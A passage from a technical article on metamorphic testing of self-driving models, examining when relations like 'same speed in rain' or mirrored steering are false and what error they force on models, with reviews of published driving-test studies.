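A car that doesn't slow down gets nearer to the limit of its grip, where the front tyres need a rapidly growing angle for each extra bit of sideways force. Its driver may have to steer by more than 1.8 degrees, whereas a driver who slows down steers by less. Rain can therefore increase or decrease the correct angle, depending on whether the driver slows down. The Highway Code's advice for unresponsive steering in the wet is to ease off the accelerator and slow down gradually.

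On an icy road with a friction coefficient of 0.1, no car can take the 200-metre bend faster than about 14 m/s (50 km/h). If a tester adds ice to a frame recorded when the car was travelling at 25 m/s, no steering angle will keep the car on that curve, so the dry-road angle is no longer a meaningful comparison.

### When the best path changes

Rain can change the best path round a bend, even though the bend itself stays the same. A driver may steer around standing water, or beside the worn wheel tracks where water collects. At 20 m/s, the same car needs at most about 0.4 degrees of steering at the road wheels to move half a metre sideways in a smooth curve over 40 m of road, which a one-degree band would allow. Making the same move over 20 m takes about 1.7 degrees, so a good driver who did it would fail the test. This matters only if the transformation puts water on the road, which a uniform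 layer of fog doesn't do.

Snow can also hide the lane markings. Deng and colleagues used an image-generating network to remove the lane lines from 476 road images and required the steering to stay the same within their 1.39-degree band. Two of their driving networks, Epoch and Resnet101, passed on every image. The third, VGG16, failed on 16% of them. Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that VGG16 used the lines to steer.

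Whether those failures are faults depends on what else the image shows. If the edges of the road are clear, a good driver would hold the same course without the lines. On a wide road under snow, drivers tend to follow the tracks of the cars ahead, which may not match the hidden lanes. The United Nations regulation lists missing lane markings and bad weather among the events in which a lane-keeping system should hand control back to the driver, but a network that can only output a steering angle cannot do so.

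Epoch's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The version of Epoch that predicted speed failed the slower-at-night relation on 93% of 942 images. Deng and colleagues noticed that Epoch did well when its output was supposed to stay the same and badly when it was supposed to change, and they suspected that the network was too simple. If so, Epoch may have passed the lane-line test only because it barely responds to the image.

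A driver needs to see less of the road to steer than to stop. At 25 m/s, a driver can steer by perhaps the next second or two of road, which is 25 to 50 m, but stopping takes about 70 m even in the dry. So in some fog, a driver should already have slowed down but can still see where to steer. In thicker fog, the image no longer shows the curve of the road, and a model could match its clear-weather steering only by luck or from memory of earlier frames.

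### Where the invariance holds

For an ordinary car, these calculations suggest roughly the following:

| Conditions | Same speed | Same road-wheel angle, within about one degree |
|---|---|---|
| Drizzle, or fog with 200 m of visibility | Nearly true | True |
| Heavy rain | False on fast roads | Nearly true, except around standing water |
| Fog with well under 100 m of visibility | False on fast roads | Nearly true while the lane is visible |
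| Heavy snow or ice | False | False on fast bends and where snow hides the lane |

Models that output a planned path don't fit neatly into either column. If the points of the path are equally spaced in time, the path gives both speed and direction. In three seconds, a car travels 75 m at 25 m/s and 60 m at 20 m/s. The two paths can follow the same line and still end 15 m apart, so a tester who compares them point by point would report a large violation for a model that had correctly slowed down.

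## What a false relation costs a system that satisfies it

If a tester requires a car's speed in heavy rain to be within 5 km/h of its speed on a dry road, a model that correctly slows from 100 km/h to 80 km/h in the rain will fail. This false alarm wastes some of the engineers' time, but it doesn't change the car, and anyone who looks at the case can see that the model was right.

The damage is greater if the developers trust the test. They may retrain the model until it passes, for example on rainy images labelled with dry-road speeds. The violations then disappear, but the car drives too fast in the rain, too slowly in the dry, or both. Designers can cause the same harm by building a false relation into the model from the start. Either way, the model must have some minimum error, which can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

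### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Wang and colleagues developed the theory for networks whose design forces them to satisfy a relation exactly. They call such a relation a symmetry and name the three cases that the upside-down digits illustrated.

| Case | Does the transformed input occur in use? | Do the correct answers satisfy the relation? | Same label upside down | Same speed with heavy rain added |
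|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | 0 | A queue moving at 20 km/h |
| Incorrect | Yes | No | 6 | A fast motorway |
| Extrinsic | No | There is nothing to compare | 4 | The inside of a tunnel |

A relation is false if it is incorrect for at least one input in use. The mirror relation can be false because flipping an image does not change which side of the road the law requires cars to drive on.

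### The smallest error an invariant model can have

Take one stretch of motorway, where the correct speed is y₁ in the dry and y₂ in the rain. An exactly invariant model has to output the same speed, c, in both. If the two conditions are equally common, its mean squared error is

½(y₁ − c)² + ½(y₂ − c)² = (m − c)² + ¼(y₁ − y₂)²

where m is the average of y₁ and y₂. The developers can make the first term on the right zero by choosing c = m. The second term doesn't contain c, so no choice of speed can reduce it. It is the variance of the two correct answers.

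If the correct speeds in two conditions are 100 and 80 km/h, a model that must output the same speed in both does best with 90. It is then wrong by 10 km/h in each condition, and its mean squared error is 100. More training data or a larger network would not reduce this error.

The same reasoning applies to any number of versions of an input, however often each occurs. The error is smallest when the model outputs the average of the correct answers, weighted by how often each version occurs, and the remaining error is the weighted variance of those answers. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem for invariant models that sums this remaining error over all inputs. Their theory assumes invertible transformations, and adding rain is not invertible, but this step of the proof only needs a set of inputs that share one output.

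Squared error is a poor guide to danger, though. If it rains only a tenth of the time, the best single speed by this measure rises from 90 to 98 km/h and the mean squared error falls to 36, but the model now drives 18 km/h too fast in the rain. A car that always drove at 80 km/h would be much safer in the wet, yet its mean squared error would be 360.

For an equivariance relation, the tester has to undo the prescribed change before computing the variance of the correct outputs. Suppose the correct steering is 4 degrees right on an image and 3 degrees left on its mirror image. Reversing the sign of the second angle gives 3 degrees right. A model that satisfies the mirror relation exactly does best by steering 3.5 degrees right on the original and 3.5 degrees left on the mirror image. It is then wrong by half a degree on each, with a squared error of 0.25, the variance of 4 and 3. The variance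 formula holds for any prescribed change that preserves distances between outputs, as a change of sign does.

Wang and colleagues checked both bounds on an artificial task with four inputs related by 90-degree rotations. They generated the correct answers from random polynomials, so the answers did not follow the rotations. Over 100 runs, the average error was 1.002 times the predicted minimum for an invariant network and 1.001 times for an equivariant one.

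### What a tolerance band changes

Most driving tests allow some difference. Call the model's speeds h₁ in the dry and h₂ in the rain, and suppose they may differ by at most ε. The gap between the correct speeds can't be larger than the model's error in the dry, plus the gap between its own two speeds, plus its error in the rain. The two errors must therefore add up to at least |y₁ − y₂| − ε, and the worse of them is at least half of that:

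worse error ≥ (|y₁ − y₂| − ε) / 2

With a band of 5 km/h, the unavoidable error is (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5 km/h, only a quarter less than the 10 km/h without a band. A model that drives at 92.5 km/h in the dry and 87.5 km/h in the rain achieves this minimum.

If the tolerance band is at least as wide as the difference between the correct answers, a system can satisfy the relation without error. On the 200-metre bend, slowing from 90 to 72 km/h changes the correct road-wheel angle by about a third of a degree. Exact invariance would force an error of at least a sixth of a degree in at least one of the two answers, but a one-degree band forces none. For speed, a band of 20 km/h would also remove the forced error, but it would pass a car that drove 20 km/h faster in the rain.

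The inequality also explains why accurate models trigger false alarms. If a model is within 2 km/h of the correct speed in both conditions, its two speeds must differ by at least 16 km/h, so it will fail any test with a narrower band. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) similarly argues that a strictly equivariant network has errors at least proportional to the amount by which the correct answers break the symmetry. It therefore recommends networks that satisfy the symmetry only approximately.

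### Digits and robots

In an experiment with printed digits, Wang and colleagues trained a network that must give the same label to an image and to all its quarter turns and mirror images. Half a turn changes a 6 into a 9, so if the two digits are equally common, the network should get at most half of them right. It scored 63% on 6 and 76% on 9, while an ordinary network scored 95% and 96%. The researchers suspect the constrained network exceeded 50% because in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6. In those fonts the symmetry would be extrinsic, and the network could learn to tell the digits apart.

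The invariant network did about as well as the ordinary one on the other eight digits, and two points better on 8. Its overall score was 92.5%, against 96.6% for the ordinary network. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see a modest drop and could easily miss that the network got more than a third of the 6s wrong. A false relation in driving could cause errors that are just as concentrated, on fast, wet roads.

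On handwritten digits, the invariant network scored 91.8% on 2s and 95.0% on 5s, compared with 98.6% and 98.5% for the ordinary network. Flipping a handwritten 2 top to bottom can produce a 5, which someone who checked the symmetry by thinking about 6 and 9 would probably have missed.

The robot experiment tests a version of the mirror relation. In a simulator, a robot arm had to either stack a triangle on a cube or sort the two by pushing each to its own side. The network had to reverse the arm's sideways movement whenever the image was flipped. This is correct for stacking but not for sorting, because the triangle belongs on the same side whichever way round the objects start. A network with this symmetry can't distinguish left from right, so it should succeed at no more than half of the sorting jobs. If half of all the jobs are stacking, its maximum overall success rate is 75%. The network's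 success rate stayed close to the predicted maximum as the mix of jobs varied, while an ordinary network's rate hardly changed.

An extrinsic symmetry does not limit the achievable success rate in this way, but it can still hurt performance. In another version of the sorting job, the two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so a flipped image never matched a real one. The network could now tell left from right, but only by learning the shades. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

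In other tasks, an extrinsic symmetry helps. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) gave networks two pictures of three toy ducks and asked how far the ducks had turned between them. When the camera looked down at an angle, rotating the picture gave a view that the camera would never produce. Networks invariant to such rotations still beat ordinary ones, especially when training data was scarce. When the researchers changed the labels so that the symmetry became incorrect, the highest accuracy an invariant network could reach was 62.5%, and the network's accuracy matched that limit.

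Even a slightly incorrect symmetry can be worth imposing if it makes up for missing data. *Certified World Models* (2026) describes networks that learned how an object moves in a simulated bowl. They were trained on only some directions and tested on the full circle. When the bowl was perfectly round, the network with built-in rotational symmetry did 68 to 320 times better than an ordinary one in the directions missing from training. Its error grew steadily as the bowl became less round, and beyond a small measured asymmetry the ordinary network did better. A developer might therefore reasonably train with a nearly true relation, but this would not justify treating every violation of it as a fault.

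An incorrect symmetry can affect a model's confidence as well as its answers. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends the bounds to calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Its experiments show that a mismatched symmetry can make calibration worse. This would matter for a car that hands control back to the driver when its confidence is low.

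### Models that ignore changes that matter

A network can also become too invariant without anyone imposing a symmetry. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers that can also run backwards, turning internal values into an image. They took the values that determine one picture's class scores and combined them with the remaining values from another picture. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes.

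"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces the problem largely to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to get the label right but not for using the rest. In one experiment, every handwritten digit in the training set had a background texture that revealed its label. A standard network made no errors in training, but when the researchers shuffled the textures, it got 87.8% of the digits wrong. Random guessing would get 90% wrong, so the network had learned the textures and almost entirely ignored the digits.

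*Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML* (Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein, 2026) describes a related problem, in which a network architecture has symmetries that nobody prescribed. A driving model with an accidental invariance would do well on tests that require its output to stay the same, as the Udacity network Epoch did when the lane lines disappeared.

Training a network to pass invariance tests can make the problem worse. Robustness training teaches a classifier to keep the same label when someone changes the pixels by up to a fixed limit. This invariance relation is true only if no change within that limit alters what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that it is false for handwritten digits at the limits researchers were using. They edited digits within those limits and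 asked 40 people to label the results.

One of the classifiers they tested came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change within the limit. On 100 images edited by a program, it gave the original label 96% of the time. But people now saw a different digit in many of these images, and the classifier agreed with them only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but the relation it guaranteed was false because changes within the limit could alter which digit people saw.

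Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect of robustness training. An ordinary network was right on 80.0% of the hand-edited digits, and robustness training reduced this to 57.9%. A network trained on both kinds of change at once was right on 71.0% of the hand-edited digits and on 79.0% of images with changes that should not affect the label, where the ordinary network had scored zero. This required people to label the edited training images. When the researchers used the original labels instead, results were much worse, and in one case accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9%.

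In all these robustness experiments the relation was false. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, found a similar loss with a relation that is provably true. Their networks had to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a graph. Attaching new points through a single link can't change which of the old links belong to that set, but attaching them through two links can, because a route through the new points may replace an old link.

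Researchers trained a network to keep its answer unchanged under single-link attachments to a graph. Violations fell from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method, and accuracy on unaltered graphs stayed the same. But when a two-link attachment changed the correct answer, the network changed its own in only 66.0% to 79.0% of cases, down from 97.6%. It had apparently learned to discount attached points in general.

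The usual checks would have missed this loss. When Dong and Qin changed the answer by lowering the weight of an existing link instead, the network still responded about 99.5% of the time. The loss appeared only when the change resembled the one the network had learned to ignore. This suggests that developers who train a driving model to hold its speed in drizzle should check that it still slows down in a downpour, because checking that it slows down for a sharp bend could miss the problem.

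The loss was avoidable, because the task allows a network to be both invariant and responsive. Dong and Qin also ran the network that had no invariance training separately on each self-contained block of the graph, so that attached points could not affect the old blocks unless they joined them. This removed every violation, and the network still responded to 98.1% of the two-link attachments. Driving images, however, don't divide into independent blocks so neatly.

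### Estimating the cost without the right answers

To calculate the minimum error from these bounds, a tester has to know how far apart the correct answers are. The mean-squared bound also requires knowing how often each condition occurs. A metamorphic tester lacks this knowledge, and Wang and colleagues call the need for it the main limitation of their theory.

If the relation is true, the calculation doesn't require the correct answers. Suppose a model steers 4.0 degrees in clear air and 4.6 degrees in fog, and the correct angle is the same in both. Its two errors must add up to at least 0.6 degrees, so at least one of the angles is wrong by 0.3 degrees or more. Hoyos, Ubaru and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Symmetry as Algebra*, used this kind of reasoning on a model that predicts the forces on atoms in crystals. A crystal's symmetry rules out some forces, so if the model predicts any of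 those, they must be errors. This let them prove an error above a set size for 48% of 30,280 structures without calculating any correct forces.

A tester has to know whether a relation is true before testing a system against it. Limiting the test to small changes guarantees a true relation only if the measure of size always separates changes that preserve the correct answer from those that alter it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is, in general, as hard as solving the original task, because it would let a tester label any new image by finding the closest labelled example. A driving tester can manage without such a measure, for instance by restricting the same-speed relation to drizzle, but then the test doesn't cover heavy rain.

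A rough estimate can still be useful, because the tolerant bound depends only on the difference between the correct answers. If the correct dry-road speed is 100 km/h, the stopping-distance calculations give a correct wet-road speed of 71 to 79 km/h, which is 21 to 29 km/h lower. A model that passes a same-speed test with a 5 km/h band must therefore be wrong by at least 8 to 12 km/h in at least one of the two conditions.

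## Replacing a false invariance with a relation that holds

A tester who finds that the relation "same speed in the rain" is false can still test a car in the rain. They can apply the relation only to light rain, or apply it to the car's estimate of where the lane is instead of to its speed. They can require the car to slow down. Or they can keep the relation and treat a violation as a reason to investigate. All of these reduce false alarms, but they also limit what the test can find.

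### Restricting the conditions

The simplest repair is to leave out the inputs on which the relation is false. The heaviest rain that can be kept depends on the tolerance band and the car's speed. Suppose the tester allows the speed to change by 5 km/h, the dry road has a friction coefficient of 0.7, and a good driver with a one-second reaction time keeps the same total stopping distance in all weather. At 100 km/h, the relation then holds until rain lowers the coefficient to about 0.62, and at 50 km/h it holds down to about 0.52.

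Nobody can read those numbers from a photograph, so in practice "light rain" means whatever the rain filter produces at a low setting. The restriction also excludes heavy rain from the test, where a fault would matter most.

Applied too widely, the restriction throws away good tests as well. Rain hardly changes the steering that a bend requires, so a steering relation with a sensible band doesn't need it. Liu, Luu and colleagues, in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, compared the steering of Udacity networks in light rain with their steering in heavier rain. Rambo violated the relation on 35.3% of images in medium rain and 51.5% in heavy rain, and Autumn on 10.3% and 15.1%. A tester who stopped at light rain would have seen none of this. (In their table of relations, Liu and colleagues give these comparisons a formula that detects too little change in steering.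 Their discussion makes sense only if a violation means too much change, so the table is probably wrong.)

### Testing what the car perceives

Adding fog to a photograph doesn't move the lane, even if a good driver would change speed. A relation that requires the lane's position to stay the same is therefore true by construction, as long as the lane is still visible.

The relation has to allow for the poorer view. Suppose a perception module reports the centre of the lane every 10 m, out to 80 m, and fog limits the view to 50 m. The points within 50 m should stay within perhaps 20 cm of where they were, but it is acceptable for the module's confidence in them to fall and for the more distant points to disappear. Requiring the same confidence in fog would be another false relation, because a module that still reported the lane at 80 m with full confidence would have no visual evidence for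 it.

If the relation allows points to disappear, though, a module can pass by reporting nothing. The tester has to add a minimum range, such as 40 m when the visibility is 50 m, and justify that number.

Whether the road has stayed in the same place also depends on how the tester made the image. A filter that blends grey into each pixel doesn't change the geometry, but a generative model may. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a generative model to add pedestrians to road scenes, and the model removed some trees to make room for them. It might also shift a lane line.

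Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, tested the camera perception of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, by changing the brightness of the pixels around an obstacle. The relation tested was that if a change some way from the obstacle hid it from the detector, extending the change closer to the obstacle should leave it hidden. This is a plausible guess about how detectors behave, but it isn't a requirement of good perception, because a correct detector would detect the obstacle in both images.

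The main weakness of perception relations is that they don't cover what the car does next. A car may locate the lane perfectly in fog and still drive along it at 130 km/h. A tester can catch this by comparing the car's speed with its detection range, using the United Nations table in which 50 m of range allows a top speed of 70 km/h. This check doesn't need a source input. Neither perception relations nor the speed check work on the Udacity networks, because those networks output only a steering angle.

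### Requiring the car to slow down

The third option is to replace sameness with a direction. The tool that Deng and colleagues built for this, called RMT, turns a written rule into a formula. A tester might write that if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%. RMT then works through the sentence as follows:

1. It splits the rule into its "if" part and its "then" part and works out the grammar of the "if" part.
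2. It matches the nouns with a fixed list of things found in traffic scenes, using a score for similarity of meaning. "Person" scores 0.89 against "pedestrian", above the cut-off of 0.75, so it counts as a match.
3. It matches the verb with one of three operations: add, remove or replace. "Appears" becomes "add".
4. In the "then" part, it looks for a direction ("slow"), a qualifier ("at least") and a quantity ("30%").

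If x₁ is the predicted speed on the source image and x₂ the predicted speed on the follow-up, a rule that speed should fall by at least 30% becomes (x₁ − x₂)/x₁ ≥ 30%. A rule to slow down by an unspecified amount would become x₁ > x₂, and "keep the same" would become |x₁ − x₂| ≤ δ, where the tester sets δ. RMT then edits the images to match the "if" part of the rule.

Deng and colleagues wrote seven rules and applied them to 942 source images, all from one of the fifteen folders of a German driving dataset. After RMT filtered out unsuitable images, they had 3,846 pairs. They tested three network designs, Epoch, VGG16 and Resnet101, each trained to predict either speed or steering.

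| Change to the image | Required response | Pairs | Epoch violations | VGG16 violations | Resnet101 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian added at the roadside | Slower | 532 | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Speed limit sign added | Slower | 425 | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Pedestrian added at the roadside | At least 30% slower | 532 | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Pedestrian added, then moved closer | Slower, then slower still | 335 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
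| Lane lines removed | Same steering | 476 | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Buildings replaced with trees | Same steering | 604 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Day changed to night | Slower | 942 | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |

The sign rule shows how easily a true rule becomes false when it is extended to other signs. Deng and colleagues trace it to a Californian rule about yield signs, and drivers approaching a yield sign do have to slow down. At a speed limit sign, only drivers above the limit have to.

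The relation "slower at night" has a similar problem. If headlights show 50 m of road, the stopping formula gives a top speed of 73 km/h on a dry road. A driver doing 100 km/h by day should slow down by 27%, but one doing 50 km/h on a lit street may not need to slow down. The weaker relation, "no faster at night", holds in many more cases, but a model that always outputs the same speed still passes it.

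A directional relation also sets no upper limit on the size of the change. Resnet101 cut its speed by at least half on about 21% of the night images. All of these cases satisfy the relation, but some may have been dangerous overreactions, since a car that slows to a crawl on a motorway at dusk is a hazard.

### Where a percentage could come from

VGG16 nearly always slowed down for a pedestrian, but usually by less than 10%. Its violation rate was 8.6% when any slowdown was enough, 88.7% when the required slowdown was 10%, and 95.7% when it was 30%.

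Whether that is a fault depends on the 30% figure, which Deng and colleagues don't derive from anything. They describe it as a setting that users can change to suit their expectations. Under the Australian rule behind it, drivers should slow down and prepare to stop when pedestrians are close to the road, but the rule doesn't specify how much to slow down.

A tester could try to derive the figure from stopping distance. With a one-second reaction and dry grip, a car at 35 km/h can stop in about 17 m, so a car at 50 km/h has to slow by 30% if the pedestrian is 17 m ahead. It has to slow by 35% if the pedestrian is 15 m ahead, and doesn't have to slow at all at 28 m. A car at 30 km/h can stop in 13 m, so it could keep its speed at all three distances. No single percentage fits these cases, but a maximum speed for each distance would. Even a maximum speed is probably too strict for a pedestrian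 walking along the pavement with no sign of crossing.

### Good at staying the same, bad at changing

Across all seven rules, Epoch did poorly when its output should change and well when it should stay the same. It kept its steering steady when Deng and colleagues added rain in three different ways, violating the relation on between 0.2% and 2.1% of images. VGG16 did nearly the opposite. It violated the rain relation on 53% to 58% of images but usually slowed down for pedestrians and signs.

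Epoch would therefore rank far above VGG16 if a tester used only sameness relations, and far below it if the tester used only directional ones. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly separate them, because their average steering errors were 2.68 and 2.65 degrees. The comparison isn't entirely clean, since different networks predicted speed and steering, but it is good evidence for using both kinds of relation.

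The suspicion that Epoch barely responds to the image fits only some of these results. If its tiny changes in speed were random, it would fail a "slower" rule about half the time, which is close to its failure rates of 55% for pedestrians and 57% for signs. But it failed on 93% of the night images, so it must have predicted the same speed or a higher one on nearly all of them. It was probably responding to the darkness, but in the wrong direction.

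### What drivers thought of the violations

Deng and colleagues then asked whether people agreed with the rules. They recruited 64 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who had less than a year of driving experience. The workers looked at 345 image pairs with VGG16's predictions and rated, from 1 to 7, how reasonable each prediction on the altered image was. They didn't know which predictions violated a rule.

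If the rules were true, the workers should have given violations low ratings. For most rules, the median rating of a violation was 6, well on the reasonable side of the neutral rating of 4. The exceptions were the rules about trees and night, where violations averaged about 4 and 5. The workers therefore did not typically find violations of any rule unreasonable.

Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the violations are likely to be real errors. They point out, correctly, that the sample contained few violations for most rules. For the pedestrian rules the share was 5.36%, or perhaps three pairs in 56. But having so few violations is a reason to draw no conclusion. They also write that the mean rating was lower for predictions that obeyed the rules than for those that broke them, which is evidence against the rules. They may have swapped the two groups by mistake, but the medians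 would still not support their conclusion.

The workers didn't agree with each other very well either. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, averaged 0.37 for reasonableness. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

The study has some evidence about the 30% figure. When VGG16 predicted a lower speed for a pedestrian, the reduction was less than 10% in almost nine cases out of ten. Workers gave predictions that obeyed the "slower" rule a median of 6, so they seem to have accepted slowdowns far smaller than 30%.

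### Taking relations from traffic law

Liang and colleagues automated the writing of metamorphic relations. They gave 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules to three language models, which turned each rule into a sentence of the form "given this road, when this changes, then the car should do that". GPT-4o then checked the candidates with three yes-or-no questions, and the system kept the one with the best score. The "given" part restricts the conditions, so this format combines two of the repairs.

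Three experts in metamorphic testing judged that the relation matched the traffic rule in 93.3% of their ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. This is a good result for the language models, but a relation can match a rule and still be false. One expert objected to the relation that a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, because the car may already be driving below that speed. Another disputed relation required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, which would leave a stopped car standing at the junction.

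Liang and colleagues dealt with both by choosing suitable source inputs. Their system checks the car's recorded speed and applies the sign relation only to cars above the limit, and the green-light relation only to moving cars. This is the most convincing use of restricted conditions in these studies, because the restriction comes from the meaning of the traffic rule and barely reduces coverage.

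They did not specify how large the slowdown should be, and most traffic rules don't either. To decide whether a car had slowed enough, they measured how much the predictions of their six test models varied and required the new speed to fall below the lower end of that range. The required slowdown therefore depends on which other models are in the test, so adding an erratic seventh model could turn a pass into a violation.

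Fifteen licensed drivers then judged whether the car's response was reasonable in 118 pairs. Their judgment matched the relation's result in 66.2% of cases. By the drivers' standard, another 14.8% were false alarms and 19% were missed faults. Guessing at the same overall rates would have produced agreement about half the time, so the relations carry some information. But the drivers accepted about a third of the responses that the relations flagged, and agreement among the drivers was only fair.

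In one of the missed faults, the researchers added a red light and the car passed the test by slowing down, but drivers expected it to stop. In one of the false alarms, the car kept its speed after the researchers added snow, and drivers thought the conditions were good enough for that. Liang and colleagues reply that a car should in principle slow down in snow. They are probably right about snow on the road, but the drivers were judging a particular picture, and a car at moderate speed may not need to slow down in a light snowfall.

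### "Steering unchanged when actors are added"

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used both directional and invariance relations in closed loop. It ran two versions of InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, in the CARLA simulator and searched for situations in which one version violated a relation much more than the other. The search keeps one population of driving scenes and another of changes to those scenes, and repeatedly breeds from the combinations that expose the largest differences. An earlier version of the method, in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024), used the same two kinds of population to find violations in a single system.

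Five of the eleven relations require the car to slow down, for example at night, in rain or when a pedestrian appears. The other six apply when the car is steering to avoid an obstacle. One of these requires the steering to stay the same when the tester adds more vehicles or pedestrians.

This relation is false. Suppose a van has stopped in the lane and the car, travelling at 36 km/h, moves 1.5 m to the left over 20 m of road to pass it. For this, an ordinary car needs a road-wheel angle of about 3.5 degrees at the sharpest point. If there is also an oncoming car in the left lane, a good driver brakes and waits behind the van with the wheels straight. By the inequality for tolerance bands, a system that keeps its angles in the two scenes within one degree of each other must be wrong by at least 1.25 degrees in one of them. It either turns too little to clear the van or turns towards the oncoming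 car.

The relation would hold if the new actors stayed out of every path the car might reasonably take, as pedestrians behind a barrier would. Another relation in the group, which requires the same steering when the obstacle changes size, is harder to fix. If the van is half a metre wider, the car has to move 2 m sideways, and the peak angle rises to about 4.7 degrees.

Liu and colleagues list an opposite relation from earlier studies, in which the steering must change to reduce the risk of a collision when the tester adds a car close in front. If the scene already contains an obstacle, both relations can apply, and no system can satisfy both. The opposite relation doesn't always hold either, because a driver who finds a slower car ahead can brake without steering.

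Yousefizadeh and colleagues are more confident in their relations than this justifies. They write that a violation "does confirm the presence of a safety-relevant problem", though they acknowledge that an overly strict relation could produce wrong results. Their 12.9% estimate of false alarms covers only differences that fell below the threshold when they reran the simulation. It would therefore leave out the false alarm raised by a car that sensibly waits for oncoming traffic, because that car would violate the steering relation every time.

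The error could even reverse the comparison between versions. If the old version swerves into the path of the oncoming car and the new version brakes instead, a test based on the steering relation scores the new version as worse.

Their advice on vague relations suggests a better test. They argue that testers can use an instruction to "drive more cautiously" only once they have tied it to something measurable, such as the minimum distance to obstacles. Here, the test could require the car to keep at least a metre from everything around it, however many actors the tester adds. Either braking or steering would be acceptable.

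### Treating a violation as a question

The last repair keeps the relation but changes how a violation is interpreted. *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed using metamorphic relations to help people understand software whose inner workings they don't know. In metamorphic exploration, as this approach is called, users write down a relation they expect to hold and test it. Zhang, who applied the approach to Apollo, calls these hypothesized relations. A violation may mean that the software has a defect or that the user misunderstood it.

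This suits driving well, because testers are often unsure whether a relation holds. Deng and colleagues take a similar position when they discuss their study's limits, describing a violation as a sign of a possible fault.

However, reviewing the violations takes a long time. The three models produced 4,439 in total, and an engineer who spent two minutes on each would need about 148 hours. The number of violations is also no longer a reliable way to compare the models. If nobody knows how many of Epoch's 2,184 violations are faults, we can't conclude from these counts that Epoch is worse than Resnet101, which had 941.

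Engineers can also explain away every violation by adding exceptions. An engineer who sees the car brake behind the van can reasonably limit the steering relation to cases where the other lane is clear. If the car then swerves for a harmless shadow, the engineer could add an exception for shadows too, and would end up with a relation that describes whatever the car does. Engineers can avoid this by justifying each exception by the road, the law or the physics of the car, without relying on the output under test. Those grounds support an exception for oncoming traffic but not for a shadow.

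## Mirrored images and the sign of the steering angle

A reflection only swaps left and right, whereas rain and fog change how a car should drive. For a car keeping to its lane, the mirror relation f(Tx) = −f(x) follows from geometry, as long as a few assumptions hold.

### Deriving the relation

Suppose a car follows a left bend with its front wheels turned left by an angle θ. Reflecting the road, the car and its camera in a vertical plane along the car's centre line turns the left bend into a right bend of the same radius, and the wheels then point right by θ. The laws of motion are the same under reflection, so the reflected car follows the reflected bend.

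If the car is symmetric and its camera sits on the centre line and points straight ahead, reflection leaves both unchanged. The camera's picture of the reflected scene is then the original image flipped left to right, so a model that should output θ for the original should output −θ for the flipped image.

This argument makes four assumptions:

- The camera is in the middle of the car. Ayerdi and colleagues state this condition for the mirror relation in their monitoring system.
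- The car is symmetric. If its wheel alignment makes it pull to the right, it needs the same small correction to the left on every road, mirrored or not.
- The road has no camber, the sideways slope that drains water off it.
- The path the car should follow is itself mirrored. The middle of a lane meets this condition, but a path 20 cm to the right of the middle doesn't. Ayerdi and colleagues limit the relation to lane keeping, because cars can usually overtake on one side only.

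Mirroring an image of a cambered road also reverses the slope, so a model that could measure the slope from the image would still satisfy the relation. But a slope of 2.5% is hard to see in a photograph. If all the training roads slope down to the right, the model may learn a constant correction to the left and apply it to flipped images as well. For a car with an understeer gradient of 3 degrees per g, that correction is about 0.08 degrees at the road wheels. The outputs for the original and flipped images then differ from exact opposites by about 0.15 degrees, which is well within a one-degree tolerance band.

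If the model has inputs besides the image, the tester has to mirror those too. Speed stays the same, the rate of turn changes sign, and the left and right wheel speeds swap. *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles* (2026) used these changes to create extra training data for a network that estimates how fast a car is sliding sideways. Changing the signs alone cut the error by 11% and 9% on two cars that were not in the training data. Swapping the wheel speeds as well cut it by a further 3%, which was within the variation between training runs. Production cars therefore seem symmetric enough for mirrored data to help, but this doesn't show that the relation holds exactly for any of them.

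### A camera that is off centre

Let the camera sit a distance c to the right of the centre line. A point on the road that is X metres to the right of the centre line and Z metres ahead appears at the horizontal image position

u = p(X − c)/Z

where p is the focal length in pixels and u = 0 is the middle of the image. Flipping the image changes u to −u, and

−u = p(−X + c)/Z = p((−X + 2c) − c)/Z

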